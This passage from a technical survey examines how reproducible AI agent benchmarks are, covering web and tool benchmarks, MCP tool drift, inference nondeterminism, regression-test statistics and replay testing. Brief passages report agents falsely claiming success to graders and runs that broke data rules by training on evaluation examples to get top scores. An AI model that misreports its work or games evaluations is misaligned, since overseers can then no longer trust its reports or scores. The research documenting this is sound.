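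Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to tasks that can be completed in several ways, only one of which was recorded. FLAN-T5-XL may also have had an advantage on stored pages, because it was trained on Mind2Web's recordings and could have learned which routes the annotators preferred. On a live site, an agent can also notice and correct a mistake, whereas under the strict offline score a single mistake means the task is failed.

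The live tasks weren't exactly the recorded ones, however, because the researchers had updated dates in tasks such as flight searches and replaced tasks that website changes had made impossible. The live scores therefore measure how agents performed on recently checked tasks.

### Live tests since 2025

Xue and colleagues made such checks part of a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Of the tasks, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from another live benchmark and 75 are new. The researchers promise to replace tasks that become outdated with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but scores from different years may then come from different tasks as well as different versions of the sites.

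In the first results, people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and four other agents, including SeeAct with a newer model, scored between 28% and 31%. SeeAct scored 30.7%, down from 37.8% the year before, but the model, the tasks and the websites had all changed, so the drop doesn't show that SeeAct got worse.

Some of these agents had reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier live benchmark with 15 sites. A benchmark can evidently use live pages and still be a poor test. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic grader also relied on the agents' final messages, in which they sometimes falsely reported success.

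A live test needs a way to judge success that doesn't depend on one recorded route. Fixed rules, such as requiring a certain web address, go out of date when the site changes. Xue and colleagues therefore wrote a grader, WebJudge, which lists a task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent met the requirements. With o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. Its scores depend on the model, however. For the same Operator runs, it gave a success rate of 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which runs the benchmark's official leaderboard, asks everyone to use o4-mini for automatic grading, which keeps this part of the test fixed.

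That leaderboard also plots each agent's success, as judged by people, against its release date and draws a trend line. The line should mostly reflect improvements in the agents, but each point also depends on what the websites looked like when the agent was tested.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project, ran 22 combinations of models and agent software on Online-Mind2Web. The best, GPT-5 with SeeAct, scored 42.3%, which is below Operator's earlier score, perhaps because of the agent software. Princeton has since stopped adding new models to *Online Mind2Web*, its page for this benchmark. The scores came from live sites, but they show how 2025 agents performed on the web of 2025 and are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

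Scores in more recent tests of browser agents vary widely with the tasks. In September, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported a score of 33% on ClawBench, which consists of everyday tasks on real websites (*33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形*, 2026). In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and described other public browser benchmarks as nearly saturated too. Three office programs are a much narrower test than the open web, so both scores can be right. The scores of 30–61% from early 2025 don't show what the best agents can do now.

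Artificial Analysis found that most of the remaining errors came from agents misreading values on the screen, and that the agents usually reported the task as complete anyway. A grader that relied on the agents' final messages would miss most of these errors, on both live and stored pages.

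## Recorded tool answers: ToolBench and its replacement

Agents that call web services directly don't depend on page layouts, but the services can still change or shut down. ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues released in 2023, tested language models on more than 16,000 real interfaces (APIs) from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for services such as weather forecasts and currency conversion. For each of its 1,100 test tasks, the model chose which APIs to call, received their live answers and wrote a reply to the user. Another model then graded the run.

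### What still worked in early 2024

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested ToolBench's interfaces with calls written by GPT-4 Turbo. Of the 16,464 calls, 44.4% succeeded, 6.4% failed for lack of permission, and 49.2% failed because the interface was unavailable in some way.

These figures exaggerate how many services had disappeared. More than half of the "unavailable" results (4,247) were errors caused by how ToolBench processed the interfaces' documentation, which Guo and colleagues later fixed. Of the remaining calls, 60% succeeded. Even so, *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites 55.6% as the share of ToolBench interfaces that are "no longer available".

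Guo and colleagues also reran four of ToolBench's published evaluations on one group of 200 tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, a model trained on ToolBench's data. Each model was tested both with a method that follows a single route and with a search method that can go back and try another.

| Model and method | Published pass rate | Pass rate in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single route | 41.5% | 35.2% |
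| GPT-3.5, search | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, single route | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 57.0% | 34.0% |

ToolLLaMA with search had the best published score but came third in the rerun. To see whether missing tools could cause such drops, the researchers randomly switched off 0, 10, 20 or 50% of the working tools. Calls to the disabled tools returned a message that the interface had provided no useful information. Pass rates fell considerably as more tools went offline.

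### A grader that passed unsolved tasks

The grader was also unreliable. When Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with the single-route method three times on the same 200 tasks, it scored 33.0%, 31.5% and 37.5%. The 6-point spread is about as large as the drop from 41.5% to 35.2% in the table, so that drop may be random variation. ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop is much too large to explain this way.

Most of these passes didn't come from solved tasks. ToolBench's grader, another GPT-3.5 model, first labeled each task solvable or unsolvable. If the label was unsolvable, the agent passed regardless of its answer. In the three single-route runs, the grader accepted only 16 to 20 answers as solutions, but labeled 23 to 40 tasks unsolvable.

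This also distorted the comparison between methods. The search method scored 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0%, an average lead of about 17 points, or 33 tasks. But on the same tasks, the grader accepted only about one more answer per run from search, and judged 30 more tasks unsolvable. Search may still be better, since it also scored higher with the replacement grader (63.0% against 46.6%), but ToolBench's pass rates were poor evidence for this.

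To stop the set of solvable tasks from changing between runs, the researchers had three models judge every task once and kept 765 of the 1,100. They also made GPT-4 Turbo the grader. It agreed with people on 74% of a sample of 50 answers, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5, a difference of only three answers. The new scores usually vary by about one point, but the researchers ran each agent once and graded it three times, so that figure leaves out variation between runs of the same agent.

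### A cache, the real service and a simulator

StableToolBench puts a program between the model and the real services. When the model makes a call, the program first looks in a *cache*, a store of recorded answers filed by tool, interface and arguments. If there is no match, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo imitates the service, using its documentation and up to five recorded calls as examples. The program then adds the new answer, real or imitated, to the cache. This resembles VCR's `new_episodes` mode, with a simulator added for services that no longer respond.

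Guo and colleagues filled the cache with calls from ToolBench's released data and from their own experiments. After they removed failed calls, 164,980 records remained, 83% of them from their own experiments.

When the test was repeated with this system in place, GPT-4 Turbo with search scored 73.2% with all the tools on and 74.2% with half of them off. Scores for the other agents were similarly steady. This is to be expected, because the simulator takes over whenever a tool is off. These results show that the benchmark gives repeatable scores, but the scores could be just as repeatable if the simulator's answers were wrong.

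### Cache misses and old answers

The cache works best for the models that helped to fill it. When the researchers reran older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose earlier calls were in the cache, about 97% of calls found a match. For newer versions, the share was 88–91% with the single-route method and 76–78% with search, which tries more calls. If a task takes four independent calls, the chance that all four answers come from the cache is 89% at a 97% hit rate and 37% at a 78% hit rate.

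Suppose the shop's refund agent has to convert 40 dollars to euros for a German customer. An older model called a currency service with the amount `40`, and the cache stored the answer, 36 euros. A new model writes the amount as `40.00`. The currency service treats the two requests as the same, but a cache that compares the text of the arguments finds no match. The program then calls the real service, which returns today's value, 34 euros. If the service has closed, the simulator might return an invented value, such as 37 euros. The two models made equivalent requests but received different answers, which could affect their scores.

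A match can also cause trouble. If the new model writes `40`, it receives the old answer and tells the customer to expect 36 euros, although only 34 will arrive. A grader that sees only the trace will accept this. The pass is good evidence that the model can choose a tool and report its result, but it is wrong if the test is meant to show that customers get correct information. Guo and colleagues claim only the first. They write that a simulated weather service needs to return a reasonable temperature, which doesn't have to be the real one.

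Storing new answers also mixes records from different dates. For example, the cache might contain a February rate of 0.90 euros per dollar and November rates of 0.88 pounds per euro and 0.76 pounds per dollar. At these rates, 100 dollars would convert to 76 pounds directly, but to 79.20 pounds through euros. An agent asked for the best route would recommend going through euros, which is correct according to the records, but the extra 3.20 pounds were not available on any day.

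A model's score can then depend on which models ran before it, because their calls added records to the cache. Freezing the cache before a comparison prevents this, and Guo and colleagues did so when they measured hit rates. Storing the date of each answer and whether it came from a real service would also help.

### A simulator trained on real answers

In the 2024 paper, three people compared real and simulated answers from 70 interfaces and had trouble telling them apart. But simulated answers that look realistic to people can still change an agent's score. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), Guo, Cheng and colleagues ran agents on 158 tasks, once with the real services and once with GPT-4o imitating them, and the pass rates were much lower with GPT-4o. The researchers had to write new tasks because many of the services that the old tasks needed were gone.

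They also tested MirrorAPI, a small open model they had trained on 95,272 requests and answers from 7,437 interfaces. With MirrorAPI as the simulator, pass rates were close to those with the real services. However, its training data probably included most of the interfaces in these tasks, and it is much less accurate on others. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the real answer that runs from 0 to 100, MirrorAPI scored 74–86 for interfaces it had seen but only 36 for successful calls to unseen ones. GPT-4o scored 10–15 on both.

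Because MirrorAPI is an open model, testers can keep using the same version, whereas OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4 Turbo. But MirrorAPI can also go out of date, because it imitates the services as they were when the researchers collected its training data. It won't reflect later changes unless someone retrains it.

The 2025 paper also reports new benchmark scores, using a version of MirrorAPI trained further on cached answers. ToolLLaMA with search scored 22.9%, down from 46.6% in 2024. The model was the same, but the tool answers had changed and GPT-4o had replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the grader. Re-grading the stored 2024 runs with GPT-4o would show how much of the drop came from the grader. Without that, scores from the two versions shouldn't be compared.

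Researchers still use StableToolBench. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) used it with three other benchmarks to test whether more compact data formats reduce the amount of text agents have to process. Frozen answers suit this question fairly well, since an old exchange rate, for example, affects every format equally. The comparison could still be biased if a format led models to word their calls differently and miss the cache more often. Simulated tools are also used elsewhere, including in OpenAI's study of coding agents.

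### How often tools change on live servers

Many newer benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to tools. An MCP server gives the agent a definition of each tool, with its name, a description and the arguments it accepts.

Mo and colleagues packaged 527 tools from 70 MCP servers so that every tester runs the same software. This keeps the tool definitions fixed, but tools for news or share prices still fetch current data. The right answers to the benchmark's 95 tasks can therefore change, so a model grades each run against a list of key points. The default grader agreed with people on about 80% of the runs they checked. StableToolBench, by contrast, keeps old answers wherever it can.

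A benchmark that packages its tools also gradually falls behind the tools people use. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and dropped another 22.1%. These shares cover each server's whole history, so they don't give a monthly rate.

Some changes leave recorded calls usable. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined 604 releases of 39 servers and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's accepted arguments changed from one sampled release to the next. In 580 of them, every old call remained valid. In the other 617, the new version would reject some calls that the old one accepted, though not necessarily those in a particular trace. The official reference servers supplied more than half of the releases but accounted for only 87 of the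 changes, and the rest of the changes came from popular third-party servers.

A tool call can also stay valid while its effect changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found that when GitHub's MCP server was asked to create a repository and given only a name, version 1.3 made it public and version 1.4 made it private. A cache keyed only on the tool and its arguments would return the old answer for the new version. Adding a fingerprint of the tool's definition to the key would cause a cache miss, which a tester could notice. But this would not catch every change. DBHub, a database server, had the same tool definition in versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6, but the earlier version altered data even in read-only mode, while the later one refused the same call. The cache should therefore also record the server's version.

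Tool definitions may be hard to recover later. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the official MCP registry doesn't store them for any of its 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their registry entries. In 40.6%, a description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured the speed of such changes over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of registry entries and 3.3% of their descriptions changed. The descriptions are short summaries of servers, so tool definitions may change at quite different rates. Three-quarters of the entries observed often enough never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. If every entry were equally likely to change each day, the observed daily rate would imply that 35.8% change within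 30 days, three times the actual share. Bharti recommends checking a description again whenever its fingerprint changes, and occasionally checking the whole registry. The same approach could work for recorded tool answers, at least where a change in the tool shows up in its definition.

Servers also disappear. The share of remote servers that worked in Liu and colleagues' weekly tests fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted 1,000 registered servers on 24 October and again on 24 November. The number they couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119, though some of these failures may have been temporary. MCP itself changed in July, when a new version removed the opening exchange between agent and server. In November, 73% of the servers whose version was visible still supported only the old procedure. A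 recording that starts with the old opening exchange won't match the first request from an agent using the new version, even if the tools haven't changed.

Tool changes can affect scores considerably. Liu and colleagues had a model edit the tools in five rounds, imitating the way developers update them. GPT-5.4's average score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 7.15 to 6.77. The researchers also tested real older versions of some servers. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 with these and 7.56 with the current versions. Scores were lower with both the edited and the older tools, probably because the researchers had written the tasks for the current ones.

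## How much results vary when nothing has changed

GPT-5.4's score fell after the simulated updates to its MCP tools, but scores can also fall by chance. Language models often answer the same request differently even when the weights, prompt and tools are the same. A tester needs to know how large this variation is before blaming a lower score on an update.

### Why the same request can get different answers

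A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and the *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. The same request often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the text should be identical.

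A detailed explanation comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \to 100 + 0.4 \to 100, \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \to 100 + 0.8 \to 101.$$

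In the first sum, rounding removes each 0.4 separately. In the second, the two small numbers together are large enough to survive.

A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order in which it adds them depends on how busy the server is. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each processor core can calculate a whole sum on its own, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and combine the partial results. The refund agent's request might share a batch with three others at night and sixty at noon, and the model's scores would differ slightly. A calculation is *batch-invariant* if a request gets exactly the same result whatever the batch size.

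According to Thinking Machines Lab, the random order in which cores finish, a common alternative explanation, hardly matters when a model generates text, because running exactly the same batch again gives exactly the same numbers. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, a 2026 paper on how models store earlier text, reports an exception in which repeated calculations in the same process matched exactly at only 30% of positions. The cause was one component of an NVIDIA software library, and turning it off made the calculations repeatable.

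At temperature zero, these tiny differences change the text only if two tokens are almost equally probable. For two tokens with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}},$$

and a small shift $\delta$ in the difference between the scores changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.1. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this effect by repeating requests 50 times in batches of different sizes. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The results were similar for four models and four types of processor.

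Once one token differs between two runs, the model continues each answer from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran each of 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two answers typically began with hundreds of identical tokens. After the first differing token, the rest of most pairs diverged almost immediately.

### Repeated tests of language models

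Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared 78 times, so a snapshot test that required this exact text would have failed in 92% of the runs.

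Such differences in wording may be harmless, but accuracy can vary too. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws). On some sets, a model's best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of 100 college mathematics questions. These models are old, and the researchers used them through hosted services, where they couldn't see what caused the variation. When they ran the smallest Llama model on their own processors without speed optimisations, its output was the same every time.

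A model's average score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of its answers change. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) repeated multiple-choice tests ten times with random sampling on. A small Llama model averaged 63.4% at temperature 0.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between runs, but it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on just 62% of the questions. For a larger Llama model, the share was 96%.

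### Making outputs repeatable

When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant calculations with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The batch-invariant calculations were slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Better code for one part of the model reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software.

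vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, have since added deterministic modes. Gond and colleagues found that such a mode can slow down everyone on a server. With 11 simultaneous requests, speed fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second, even if only one request needed repeatable output. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed and then recalculates recent tokens in a fixed order. If a token doesn't match, the program goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no such correction, and users who don't need repeatable output can skip the check.

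Other developers have reduced how much batch invariance slows models down. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes batch-invariant calculations throughout training and serving with minimal loss of speed. *Detent* (2026) instead describes a method that fixes the information the serving software uses to choose between calculation methods, so that the choice no longer depends on the batch. It runs at close to normal speed.

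Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic only if the same prompt and random seed give exactly the same scores despite all such differences. vLLM's deterministic mode passed all the paper's tests with a Llama model, but with a Gemma model and the same settings, only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches matched. Many of these mismatches would be too small to change a token. The researchers built a serving program, also called Vosti, and proved that it meets their definition under stated assumptions about the underlying software. It matched in all 5,488 tests on seven models, and was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

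### Repeated runs of agents

Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because a different token can lead to a different tool call, and the tool's output then becomes part of the next prompt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined each model with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, producing 60,000 traces. For a single combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new agent that beats the previous one by two points in a single run may therefore be no better.

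Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove this variation, and it sometimes changed how well the agent performed. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero. A team that records its agent at temperature zero to get more consistent traces may therefore record a noticeably worse agent than the one its customers use.

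The runs always diverged within the first 1% of the trace. DeepSWE's runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. In one example at temperature zero, two runs of a Qwen model planning a change to Django, a web framework, began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file whose location it had guessed, and the other searched a whole directory. The first run inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

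Runs that diverge early often end differently too. With the other agent program, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so for 37.4% of tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures. Scores can also vary widely when a test awards partial credit. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

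In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in much more depth. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model combinations 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. If a team compared two of the agents using three runs each, the weaker one would appear better 28–44% of the time. The models ran on hosted services, so some of this variation may come from changes by the provider, but a team using the same services would face those changes too.

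### One trace is one draw

A trace shows one of the things an agent might have done. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong amount in 2% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that 50 recordings contain no such error is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%.$$

The shop would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of recording at least one error. If it has 50 recordings without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

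A few recorded runs can miss rare but important behaviour. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on examples meant only for evaluation. These runs included the seven highest scores. At that overall rate, a team that recorded three runs would see no rule-breaking about 91% of the time, and a team that recorded 50 would see none about 20% of the time. If a team did record a run that broke the rules, it might pick that run as its best result.

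A full replay, like Chronicle's, doesn't provide another sample of the model's behavior, because the model's choices stay the same. Rerunning the request with a live model does, but one rerun is rarely enough. If the shop records the error that occurs in 2% of runs, changes the prompt and runs the request again, the agent has a 98% chance of passing even if the change did nothing. The shop would need 149 runs in a row without the error to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the error rate is still 2%.

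Choosing recordings by their result causes a different problem. Suppose a team builds a regression test from all the tasks that DeepSWE solved in one run. The standard deviation between its runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which implies that two identical runs disagree on about

$$2 \times 500 \times 0.015^2 = 22.5\%$$

of the tasks. Half of these disagreements, about 11% of all tasks, are successes in the first run and failures in the second. Since the first run solved about 34% of the tasks, the unchanged agent would fail roughly a third of its own regression test. The team might then spend days looking for a fault in an update that hadn't changed anything.

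### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old refund agent succeeds 80% of the time and the new one 75%. If the shop runs each version $n$ times on independently chosen requests, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3475}{n}}.$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap is more than $1.96\,SE$. To detect a real gap in 80% of experiments (80% power), the true gap has to be a further $0.84\,SE$ above this threshold. The shop therefore needs $0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84)\,SE$, so

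$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.3475}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

runs of each version. At 5 to 15 dollars per run, an estimate for complex agents from Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, the 2,180 runs would cost roughly 11,000 to 33,000 dollars. Detecting a 10-point drop, from 80% to 70%, takes only about 290 runs of each version.

The shop can save many of these runs by giving both versions the same tasks. Some requests are easy for both versions and others are hard for both, and such tasks say little about which version is better. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that only the old version solves and $c$ the share that only the new one solves. The gap is $b - c$, and with one run of each version per task, the required number of tasks is

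$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,b + c - (b-c)^2\,]}{(b-c)^2}.$$

The table shows the result for a 5-point drop.

| Only the old version succeeds | Only the new version succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | about 1,090 |
| 15% | 10% | about 780 |
| 10% | 5% | about 460 |
| 6% | 1% | about 210 |

The first row shows the case where the two versions' results are unrelated, so pairing saves no runs. In the third row, pairing saves more than half of the runs. Stored traces can also supply the old version's half of each pair, as long as nobody chose them based on their results and the tools, tasks and grader haven't changed.

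Pairing saves more when the agent is more consistent. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. If it had an even chance of passing each of those 16, two runs with the same setup would disagree on a quarter of all cases, so pairing would save only about as much as in the second row.

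To decide whether a drop is real, the shop can use McNemar's test, which ignores every task where the two versions have the same result. If neither version is better, each remaining task is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Suppose 12 tasks favour the old version and three favour the new one. A fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 15 tosses only 1.8% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence of a regression. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applied a one-sided form of the test to models that developers had optimised for speed or size, and could detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%. Small drops are probably easier to detect in that case than between two different agents, since an optimised model usually gives the same answer as the original.

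Another option is to run the whole test several times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for a typical agent in their study, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of all 500 repair tasks with each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. More runs give a more precise score on those 500 tasks, but they don't show whether the improvement extends to other software.

### Regression tests for agents

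A test can also stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after every run. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent still succeeds 80% of the time or has dropped to 60%. A success is 0.75 times as likely at 60% as at 80% ($0.60/0.80$), and a failure is twice as likely ($0.40/0.20$). The test starts at 1 and multiplies by the matching ratio after each run. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the drop, it reports a regression when the product reaches 16 and a pass when it falls below about 0.21. Starting with the first run, four failures in a row are enough for a regression, and six successes in a row are enough for a pass. If the shop's budget runs out before the product reaches either limit, AgentAssay reports the result as inconclusive.

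Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, tested the system with five models and three types of task, in 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%. This reduction would probably be smaller for a drop of a few points, because each run would then provide less evidence about which hypothesis is right.

AgentAssay can also summarise each trace as a list of numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, and check whether these patterns have changed. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while pass/fail results detected none. But some of those changes could be improvements. Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving for checks that use only stored traces, but like re-grading, these checks can't test a new version.

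*AgentEval* (2026) scores each step of a run. On simulated updates, it found 94% of the regressions, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Testing only the final result would have needed four times as many cases for the same statistical power. In a pilot with real agents, the method raised 23 alarms: eight were genuine regressions, 12 were borderline and three were false. One alarm helped a team find a prompt change that had made its customer-service agent worse at looking up accounts, and the team reversed the change within hours. The pilot suggests that step-by-step scores are useful for deciding where to look for regressions.

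### What a repeatable answer leaves out

Deterministic software makes some of this easier. If a developer changes only the serving code and the output for a fixed prompt and seed changes, the developer knows without any statistics that the code must have caused it. The developer can also reproduce a rare failure exactly while looking for its cause. But a new model or prompt will change many outputs, so the developer still has to find out whether the new outputs are worse on average.

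A repeatable answer is still just one sample of what the model might do. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong amount for 2% of random seeds. With deterministic software and one fixed seed, it makes this mistake either every time or never. The shop has a 98% chance of picking a seed without the error, in which case a million repetitions would all pass. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, compare this to a computer simulation of a random process, where fixing the seed makes one run reproducible but doesn't make the process less random. They add that fixing the seed doesn't stop a database or web page from changing.

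In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish identical outputs from a stable *distribution* of outputs, in which the share of each kind of answer stays about the same when someone repeats the test. They found that tests with a single deterministic output underestimated rare dangerous behaviour, which showed up when they drew many outputs and varied the prompts. They argue against making deterministic output the default, but their evidence is mainly against testing only one output. A shop with deterministic software can still run the same request with 1,000 different seeds, estimate how often the agent pays the wrong amount, and replay any failure exactly.

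## Replaying recorded incidents to test an agent's code: Chronicle

A failure that occurs in 2% of runs is hard to reproduce by rerunning the agent, so it is also hard to check a fix. Chronicle, a testing tool that Chawla and Koul of Microsoft released in September 2026, uses a recording of the failure instead. The developer changes one part of the agent's code, runs that part live on the recorded input and replays the other steps from the trace.

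### Recording and replaying a run

The developer first marks the agent's *boundaries*, the points where the program calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. Marking each one takes one line of code. Each time the program reaches a boundary, Chronicle removes secrets and saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It labels each record with the boundary's name and the number of times the program has reached it. For the refund agent, `agent[1]` would be the model's request to look up order 812, `lookup_order[1]` the lookup, `agent[2]` the request for a refund, `issue_refund[1]` the payment and `agent[3]` the closing message.

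Chronicle also offers partial replay, called *cut-point replay*, in which the developer chooses which boundaries run live. To test a new version of the refund tool, Chronicle would return the stored results of the first three steps, then run the new tool in a sandbox with the recorded order number and amount.

### A sale of 1,000 shares

In one of Chronicle's test incidents, an agent receives a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the order tool treats the 1,000 as a number of shares. It sells 1,000 shares at about $190 each, for a total of about $190,000, instead of about five shares. The repair adds a guard to the order tool that blocks orders above a certain value.

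The cut-point test replays the model's first step from the trace, including the mistaken order, then runs the order tool and the model's next step live. The test passes if the guard blocks the order. Chawla and Koul compared it with a test that has the same pass condition but replays every step from the trace.

| Version of the order tool | Correct verdict | Every step from the trace | Cut-point test |
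|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Guard added | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guard added, plus a harmless edit | Pass | Fail | Pass |

When every step is replayed from the trace, the order tool's code never runs. The test checks the stored result, a completed sale of 1,000 shares, and fails whether or not the tool has a guard. If the developer had saved that result as the expected one, as in a snapshot test, the test would always pass, even after somebody deleted the guard.

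### Six incidents and 192 altered guards

In the benchmark's five other incidents, an agent bases a refund on the order number (as if order 812 were worth 812 dollars), sends an invoice in the wrong currency, emails too many people, pays into a substituted account, or deletes a production file. In all six incidents, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed both the repair and the harmless edit. Full replay gave identical results across 20 repetitions.

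These results show that the software works as designed, but little else. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents along with the guards and pass conditions. They also used simulated models with fixed replies, so a working replay should give the same result 20 times. The agents also have only three steps each, without the loops and retries that make real incidents hard to reproduce.

In a second experiment, Chawla and Koul tested whether the cut-point tests would detect harmful changes to the guards. They generated 192 altered versions, each with one small change, such as a different comparison sign or constant. A test detected an alteration if its verdict differed from its verdict on the correct guard. The cut-point tests detected 51 of the alterations, and full replay detected none.

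Of the 141 surviving alterations, 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label, and still blocked the action. The other 110 made no difference for the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could catch them. Some were in code that the recorded input doesn't reach, and others changed the guard's rule without changing its decision on that input. For example, an alteration might make a guard that blocks orders over $5,000 also block orders of exactly $5,000. Both versions would block the $190,000 order.

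None of the alterations that the test missed let the recorded unsafe action through, but some could matter for other inputs. For example, if someone raised the limit from 5,000 to 150,000 dollars, the test would still pass, but a mistaken sale of 700 shares (133,000 dollars) would go through. A developer can fix this by testing orders just below, at and just above the limit, as well as the recorded one.

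### When the replay stops matching the trace

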